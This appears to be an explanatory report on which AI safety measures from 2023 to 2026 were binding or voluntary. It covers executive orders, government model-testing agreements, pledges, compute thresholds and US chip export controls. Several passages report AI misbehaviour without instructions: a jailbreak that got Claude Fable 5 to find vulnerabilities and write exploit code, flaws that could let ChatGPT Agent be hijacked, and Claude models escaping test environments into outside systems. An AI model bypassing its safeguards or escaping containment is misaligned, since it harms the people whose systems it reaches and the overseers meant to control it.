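# Binding AI safety measures from 2023 to 2026: what they compel and which survived

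## What counts as a binding AI safety measure?

AI safety policy deals with the large-scale harm that advanced artificial intelligence could cause, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, enabling a crippling cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Since 2023 governments have responded with statutes, export rules, executive orders, testing agreements and summit declarations, and AI companies have added promises of their own. Only some of these measures, which people often group together as "AI regulation", give anyone the power to enforce them, for example by letting an official take a company's product off the market.

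A binding measure is a rule with legal force that specifies who must act, what they must do or not do, and what happens if they don't comply. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can leave or break without legal penalty. The difference matters in the debate over whether AI policy work gets results, because counting every signed declaration as a success gives a much higher total than counting only fines.

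### Legal forms and who can undo them

Nearly all AI safety measures from governments and companies take one of five forms. They are, from hardest to easiest to undo, statutes, agency rules, executive orders, contracts or agreements, and public pledges.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and as a rule only the legislature can change it, so an American president cannot repeal one alone. Courts can strike a statute down, and Congress can displace a state statute with federal law (preemption). Most of these changes take months at best and often years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some duties under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and the proposal was still in negotiation the following May (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

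Legislatures often leave the details to an agency, which writes rules that also have legal force. To repeal such a rule, a US agency normally has to write another one. It publishes a proposal, takes and considers public comments, publishes the final text and usually waits at least 30 days before the change takes effect. *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration’s Regulations?*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, also describes a faster route. Both houses of Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval, and if the president signs it, the law treats the rule as though it had never been in effect. The agency then may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same".

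Export controls are also agency rules, but the Commerce Department can change them much faster because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual notice and comment. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell H200-class chips to China and began judging each application on its merits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect the day it was published.

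An administration can also stop enforcing a rule without changing its text. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips. Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* reports that the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS begins rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the regulations remained unchanged because BIS had not yet published a formal notice. But officials had been told not to enforce them, so the effect on chip exporters was much the same as if the rule had already been rescinded.

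An executive order is a president's instruction, mostly to the government itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* treats it as well established that an order has the force of law only where the president draws on a power from the Constitution or from Congress. Any later president can cancel it immediately. The same service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example from labour policy. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that one in January 2009. A new president can also immediately tell agencies to withdraw their guidance, according to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What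 Can President Trump “Undo”?*

Contracts and agreements, such as a company's arrangement to let a government institute test its models, last as long as both sides want them to. How quickly one side can leave depends on the notice the text requires. A contract can be fully legally binding if it lets one party sue the other to enforce it. An agreement without that remedy is a voluntary commitment, even if it looks official.

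A public pledge is weaker still, since the signer can drop it on any day without asking anyone. The cost is embarrassment.

A voluntary promise can become legally binding. By 2025 the major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks, documents that set out how they would assess and limit severe risks, but nothing obliged them to follow these documents. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish such a framework. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credited the companies with starting the practice voluntarily but complained that not all of them reported consistently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to let the state enforce years of corporate commitments. Similarly, Christoph explains that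 if a company under scrutiny in the EU offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

### Two tests for any measure

The first test is what a measure compels. This has five parts: who must act, what they must do, the deadline, the penalty, and the enforcer. SB 53's rule on incidents includes all five. Developers of the most capable models must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they don't, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A measure that lacks any of these parts is much weaker. For example, a company with no deadline can always comply later, and it has little reason to fear a penalty that no official has the power to seek.

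A measure can pass this test and still be lenient. SB 53 lets developers set many of the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, so a company can limit its duties by promising less. Some official documents fail the test. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for AI models describes them as "not legally binding", even though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The binding obligations come from the AI Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

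The second test asks what has become of the measure since. Six labels cover the possibilities.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| In force and used | The duty applies now, and an authority has exercised its powers under it, for example by refusing a licence, demanding documents, opening a case or imposing a fine. |
| In force but untested | The duty applies now, but no authority is publicly known to have exercised its powers under it. |
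| Enacted but not yet in force | The legislature or agency has finished its work, but the duty starts on a later date. |
| Weakened | The measure still applies, but legislators or officials have narrowed it, delayed it or reduced its penalties. |
| Revoked | The measure no longer binds anyone, whether because of a repeal, a court ruling or an order to stop enforcing it. |
| Voluntary | Participants can leave or ignore the measure without legal penalty. |

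"Used" covers more than fines because companies may change their behavior in response to other enforcement steps. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms, began to impose its transparency and risk duties in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms that might have treated the law as a formality still changed course once they saw the Commission asking for information and publishing preliminary findings.

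"Untested" is harder to interpret. Companies may be obeying a law so well that the regulator has no reason to act, or they may be breaking it while the regulator lacks the staff to notice. Outsiders may be unable to tell these cases apart for years.

The labels apply to individual rules, so rules within the same programme can have different labels. For example, the Diffusion Rule is revoked, while other chip controls remain in force.

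### A pledge that fails: the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI with about 50 participants, many of them political leaders or heads of AI companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out the resulting declaration, whose signers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

Parts of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sound demanding. In the copy on Government.nl, the Dutch government's website, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. They will also support independent external evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence repeats the qualifier "as appropriate".

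The Paris Call declaration fails the first test. It has named signers and describes recognisable acts, but it sets no deadlines, has no penalty for a company that does nothing, and gives no body the power to check. In its firmest line, the signers promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. That promise adds nothing in countries that have no such standards, or in countries that enforce them, where companies already had to comply. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

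Even the list of signers is unsettled. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, with a note that the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. The French and Dutch copies also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy leaves it out. These differences hardly matter in a pledge, but they would be unworkable in a statute, because a court would need to know which text applied and to whom.

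The Paris Call is therefore voluntary. So are the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted by early December 2026. According to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland. Such pledges may still do some good. They can establish common terms, and a legislature can later write a voluntary practice into law and attach a penalty to it, as happened with SB 53.

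### Training compute, the usual threshold

A law on the most capable models has to define which models those are, ideally before they are built. Most legislators use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 starts at ten times that, 10^26.

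For many language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

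*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by the Llama Team at Meta, supplies the numbers for an example. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. It puts the model at nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of California's. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and California's after about 41 trillion. These calculations are based on a model from July 2024 and don't show how large models are in late 2026.

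The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for any given token would be counted as having 50 billion.

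A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose models give the example of a language model trained for 370,000 processor-hours on H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. That margin could decide whether the law applies to a model close to a threshold, but it would not matter for Llama 3, since anything from 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP falls between the two thresholds.

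The rules differ on which compute a company must count toward the threshold. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Commission also counts compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Because of this last exclusion, a small model can acquire much of a larger model's ability and still fall below the threshold.

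Compute is thus a proxy for capability, and it may become a less accurate one over time. SB 53 allows for this by directing California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### What falls inside the subject

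This definition excludes rules on deepfakes, companion chatbots, hiring and copyright unless they bear on the most capable models. Many of these rules are binding, and some are stricter than anything in SB 53, but they mostly address harm to individuals from ordinary systems. Including them would greatly overstate how much has been done about catastrophic risk. Some laws contain both kinds of rule. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and it also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is the duty that matters for safety.

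The defeat of a hostile bill belongs in a separate category. In July 2025 the US Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote compelled no company to do anything, so it fails the first test outright. It still belongs in the record because the moratorium threatened the states' freedom to make and enforce binding rules, and California enacted SB 53 less than three months later. Advocates of AI regulation also spent a good part of that year on this kind of work. Such a victory is less secure than a statute, since the losing side can bring the same proposal back in the next bill.

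## Must developers show their models to a government before release?

No US federal law requires developers to show a model to officials before releasing it. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest, but it required developers to report on their models, not to give officials access to them. The European Commission can evaluate models, but providers don't need its permission to launch them. Almost all other arrangements in the US and UK have been voluntary.

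### Executive Order 14110 and its reports

The order drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or had shown an intent to develop, very large "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). These models could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon.

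The order required companies to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from attack. They had to state who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded the weights against theft. They also had to report the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model, and what they had done about the findings. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover any that a company had run on biological weapons, software exploits or a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

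The reporting duty began at 10^26 operations of training compute, the threshold California later chose for SB 53. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a fast enough internal network and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of peak.

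In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun compelling developers to report information, including safety test results. The filings are not public, so outsiders know what Commerce asked but not what developers reported. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies above the threshold to notify it every quarter of any qualifying work they were doing or planned to do within six months. The bureau never finalized the rule. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

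The duty met most of the first test for a binding measure, because it specified the companies, the information and the department in charge. The penalty was less clear, since section 4.2 set no fine and relied on the Act, which makes it a crime to wilfully refuse a lawful demand for information. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, disputed that this demand was lawful. It argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden had no authority to use it to regulate AI. The order was revoked after roughly a year of use, before any court ruled on the point.

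### Access by agreement

Britain never tried to compel reports from developers. In November 2023, around the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, with researchers and a budget but no legal power to demand access to a model. Several leading developers agreed at the summit that governments should test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that some had yet to let the institute do so.

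Access improved later in 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and shifted its focus more towards crime and national security. The institute still needs the companies' consent to test their models.

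The American counterpart was the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements didn't provide for any public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier companies.

The Trump administration revoked Biden's order but kept the institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. NIST did not say which terms had changed.

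On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed more testing agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the purpose as measuring capabilities and "driving voluntary product improvements". Meta was not among the new partners. All these arrangements, British and American, are voluntary. They still go further than Executive Order 14110 in one respect, because testers can use the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of what it can do.

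### What a test involves

A government tester needs to know how much damage a model could help someone do and how hard its safeguards are to get past. Testing these requires different versions of the model. If the public version refuses to write an exploit for a software flaw, the tester learns something about the safeguards but not whether the model could have written the exploit. Someone who stole the weights or found a way past the safeguards might not face that refusal.

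Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, to give feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where government staff have an advantage over private evaluators because they can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons or foreign hacking tools.

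By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by company, or say how many evaluations took place before a release or how many led a developer to change anything.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The company said it fixed the flaws within one business day, and that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI found the two flaws after the product had launched, so this is good evidence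 that outside testing improves products but weaker evidence for testing *before* release.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 after postponing the signing in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). It is the first federal order to set up a procedure for the government to examine models before release. The procedure has four steps, set out in the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

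1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's electronic spying agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop, with other agencies, a classified set of tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting CISA and White House officials. Developers can approach the government about a model they are still building.
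3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The idea is that organisations such as power companies and banks can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get hold of it.

The 30 days end when the model is released to partners, which may be well before its public release. If the public release came two weeks later, officials would have first seen the model more than six weeks before ordinary users.

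Executive Order 14409 has no compute threshold. It covers models that score high enough on tests of cyber capabilities, whatever their size. This avoids the weakness of compute as a proxy, but a model that could help design a pathogen would fall outside the process if it were mediocre at hacking. Companies also can't know in advance whether their model will qualify, because both the tests and the passing score are secret.

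In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposes federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors because they don't depend on developers for money. There are also no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a bank that wanted early access would not know how to qualify. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order provides no new funding.

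None of this compels a developer to do anything. Section 3 states that it does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June credits that restriction to David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, who regards licensing as a way for the biggest labs to capture their regulator. But the restriction applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

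### What refusing cost Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. That is the account in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An administration official told Axios that the alarm was over a jailbreak of Mythos. (A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards.)

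The same official said the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter putting both models under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even one living in the United States, and faced financial and civil penalties for not complying. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

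The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip equipment bound for particular buyers in China, but it had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

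The two sides then negotiated. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos on 26 June for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the fix was probably not worth a worldwide shutdown.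 Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published a case against it.

Anthropic had refused a request to hold back a product, not a test. It already had a testing agreement with CAISI and, by its own account, had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind Executive Order 14409, but this cooperation did not protect it. The testing agreement did not prevent the problem either, since Amazon found the bypass after launch. CAISI may not have looked for the bypass, may have missed it, or may have seen it and thought it minor, and no public evidence shows which.

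After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government more access than before. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it committed to give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, and to have its own staff work alongside the testers. It also promised computing power for government research and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would have worried about a government that could turn off its models at will.

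Lutnick's letter clearly passes the first test because it applied to a named company, prohibited a specific act with immediate effect, and was backed by penalties and an enforcer. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as the first government action to take a model off general sale. On the second test, the letter now counts as revoked, although the government still has the power it used to issue it.

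### The delay to GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the limited preview was part of its ongoing engagement with the government and that officials had requested it. The company added that this was not how it preferred to release models. According to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that complying was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible.

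The restrictions ended about two weeks later. GPT-5.6 was due for general release on 9 July, after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). A White House official told Axios that the administration had not given OpenAI a "green light", because companies do not need one (Axios, 8 July 2026, *Scoop*).

The official was legally right, because OpenAI could have launched in June without breaking any law that applied to it at the time. But it had just watched its main rival refuse and lose both its new models within days. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the GPT-5.6 preview "government-mandated", which overstates the law but fairly describes OpenAI's position. The delay also doesn't show that testing found a problem, since the request seems to have come before the review.

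### A framework that the public can't read

Agencies met the 1 August deadline that Executive Order 14409 set for designing the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure models' offensive cyber abilities and that the government invites labs to take part but does not compel them.

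It is reasonable to classify the hacking tests, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on them. These risks are a much weaker reason to hide the procedure around the tests. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, found in early August that many details of the process remained confidential. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not reveal which companies were participating, although DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency wanted access to all models.

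The government had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), although groups on both the left and the right were calling for its publication. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies had seen it but most open-source developers had not. Companies that know the procedure can plan launches around it, while others may not learn of it until an official calls them. Sacks had opposed licensing because he thought it would favour the biggest labs, and a secret voluntary process can also favour them.

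The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and says it is unclear whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters directly to UK AISI, because its access depends entirely on the developers' consent. Most of them are American companies, which have far more to fear from the US government than from the UK government.

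### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's new preferred term for AI. The companies had reason to reassure people after recent incidents involving their models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

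The accord sets out four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The first is the company's own controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. These controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as unintended hacking. Second, a separate internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

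This structure is sensible and resembles the way banks organise their risk controls. Its weakness is that reports of problems go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives a government tester access to the model. The accord sets no deadline and no penalty for skipping a layer. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

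The signers disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until that happens, the accord remains voluntary, like the Paris Call.

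### Is voluntary access enough?

The case for voluntary testing is that companies have their own reasons to take part. Government testers know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a private lab can't easily find out, and a developer would much rather learn about a flaw from them than from a criminal. Developers may also be more open with testers who can't punish them. Between January 2025 and May 2026, no federal rule required developers to report anything about their models, yet CAISI kept its two existing partners and gained three more. The companies also routinely handed over versions with the safeguards removed, which Executive Order 14110 had never required. Their cooperation in this period is stronger evidence of willingness than anything since, because Lutnick's letter changed the possible consequences of refusing.

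Critics reply that these agreements give the government access to models but no control over them. A tester who finds something alarming can tell the company and other officials but cannot make them act. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the danger. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told Roll Call (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026) that Congress should make federal review mandatory. Senator Josh Hawley wants Congress to pass his bill that would do so.

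The US government can sometimes keep a model off the market, as it showed in June 2026. The Commerce Department had one model withdrawn and the White House delayed another by two weeks, but neither used a power that came with testing. The Commerce Department relied on an export law that applies to foreigners' access, so a company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. The White House relied on OpenAI's judgement about what would happen if the company refused. A government that works this way can stop a release for poor reasons as easily as for good ones, and developers have no published standard to meet and no obvious way to show that they have met one.

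Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing to clients, predicted in June that companies could come to feel they have to follow the voluntary process. That was a good prediction, but for safety, such pressure is a poor substitute for a rule. It depends on which officials are in office and how they feel about a particular company, and it weakens once a developer decides the officials are bluffing.

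The companies that volunteer their models for testing are best placed to judge whether voluntary testing is enough, and two of the most cooperative have asked for a law. On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI published a strategy paper calling for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Four weeks later, when Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it wrote that the rules should become "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Both companies have a commercial motive, since a mandatory test would bind rivals who now skip it and would be hardest on small ones. But they would have little reason to ask for a law if they expected every serious competitor to keep volunteering.

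## What do the US chip export controls forbid, and how have they changed?

Before the Commerce Department applied export law to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had used that law in AI policy mainly to control hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, and since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to sell the best ones to China. These controls clearly pass the first test for a binding measure, since they define the products and destinations, name an enforcer and set prison sentences for violations. Their record on the second test is mixed, because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten them repeatedly and the Trump administration has used some of them in bargaining.

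### How a chip control works

An exporter first checks whether the chip is on the Commerce Control List, which describes products by technical performance rather than brand. AI chips come under entry 3A090.

The exporter then looks at where the chip is going and who will own it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, requires a licence to send listed chips to many countries. It also requires one for any buyer that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence, as does a sale to its Beijing office.

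If the sale needs a licence, BIS decides whether to grant it, in consultation with other agencies. It applies one of three standards: a presumption of approval, case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. A presumption of denial is close to a ban. BIS can move a product from one standard to another without changing the list.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule limited to exports from the United States would not cover them. BIS restricts them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

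A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Without proving intent, BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a $100 million illegal sale could cost the seller $200 million. BIS can also bar offenders from exporting at all, which may be worse for a chip company than the fine.

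### Measuring a chip

The October 2023 rule judges chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and multiplying each speed by its bit length puts both on the same scale. If the results differ, the highest counts. Companies often advertise a speed that relies on skipping zeros in the data, which can be double the "dense" speed the rule uses.

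A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. According to Baker McKenzie, it is meant to stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several small ones.

A data-centre chip falls into the more tightly controlled category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The second category, 3A090.b, catches weaker chips. As Export Compliance Daily sets out, a chip belongs there if it has either:

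- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both categories if their TPP is below 4,800, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Most gaming processors are therefore exempt.

The table applies these tests to four Nvidia chips. The 16-bit speeds come from Nvidia's data sheets, except the H20's, which comes from widely reported specifications.

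| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Caught in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |

Nvidia designed the A800 to fall outside the previous rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on 7 October 2022. That rule covered a chip only if it was both fast at calculation and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so the company cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the calculating speed and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate condition, which brought the A800 under the controls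 because its TPP of 4,992 was just above the threshold.

Nvidia then designed the H20 around the new rule. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold, so another 2 trillion operations a second would have put it on the list. It also passes the density test only because the chip is large for its performance. A chip with the same performance and an area of 740 square millimetres or less would have had a density of at least 3.2 and needed a licence.

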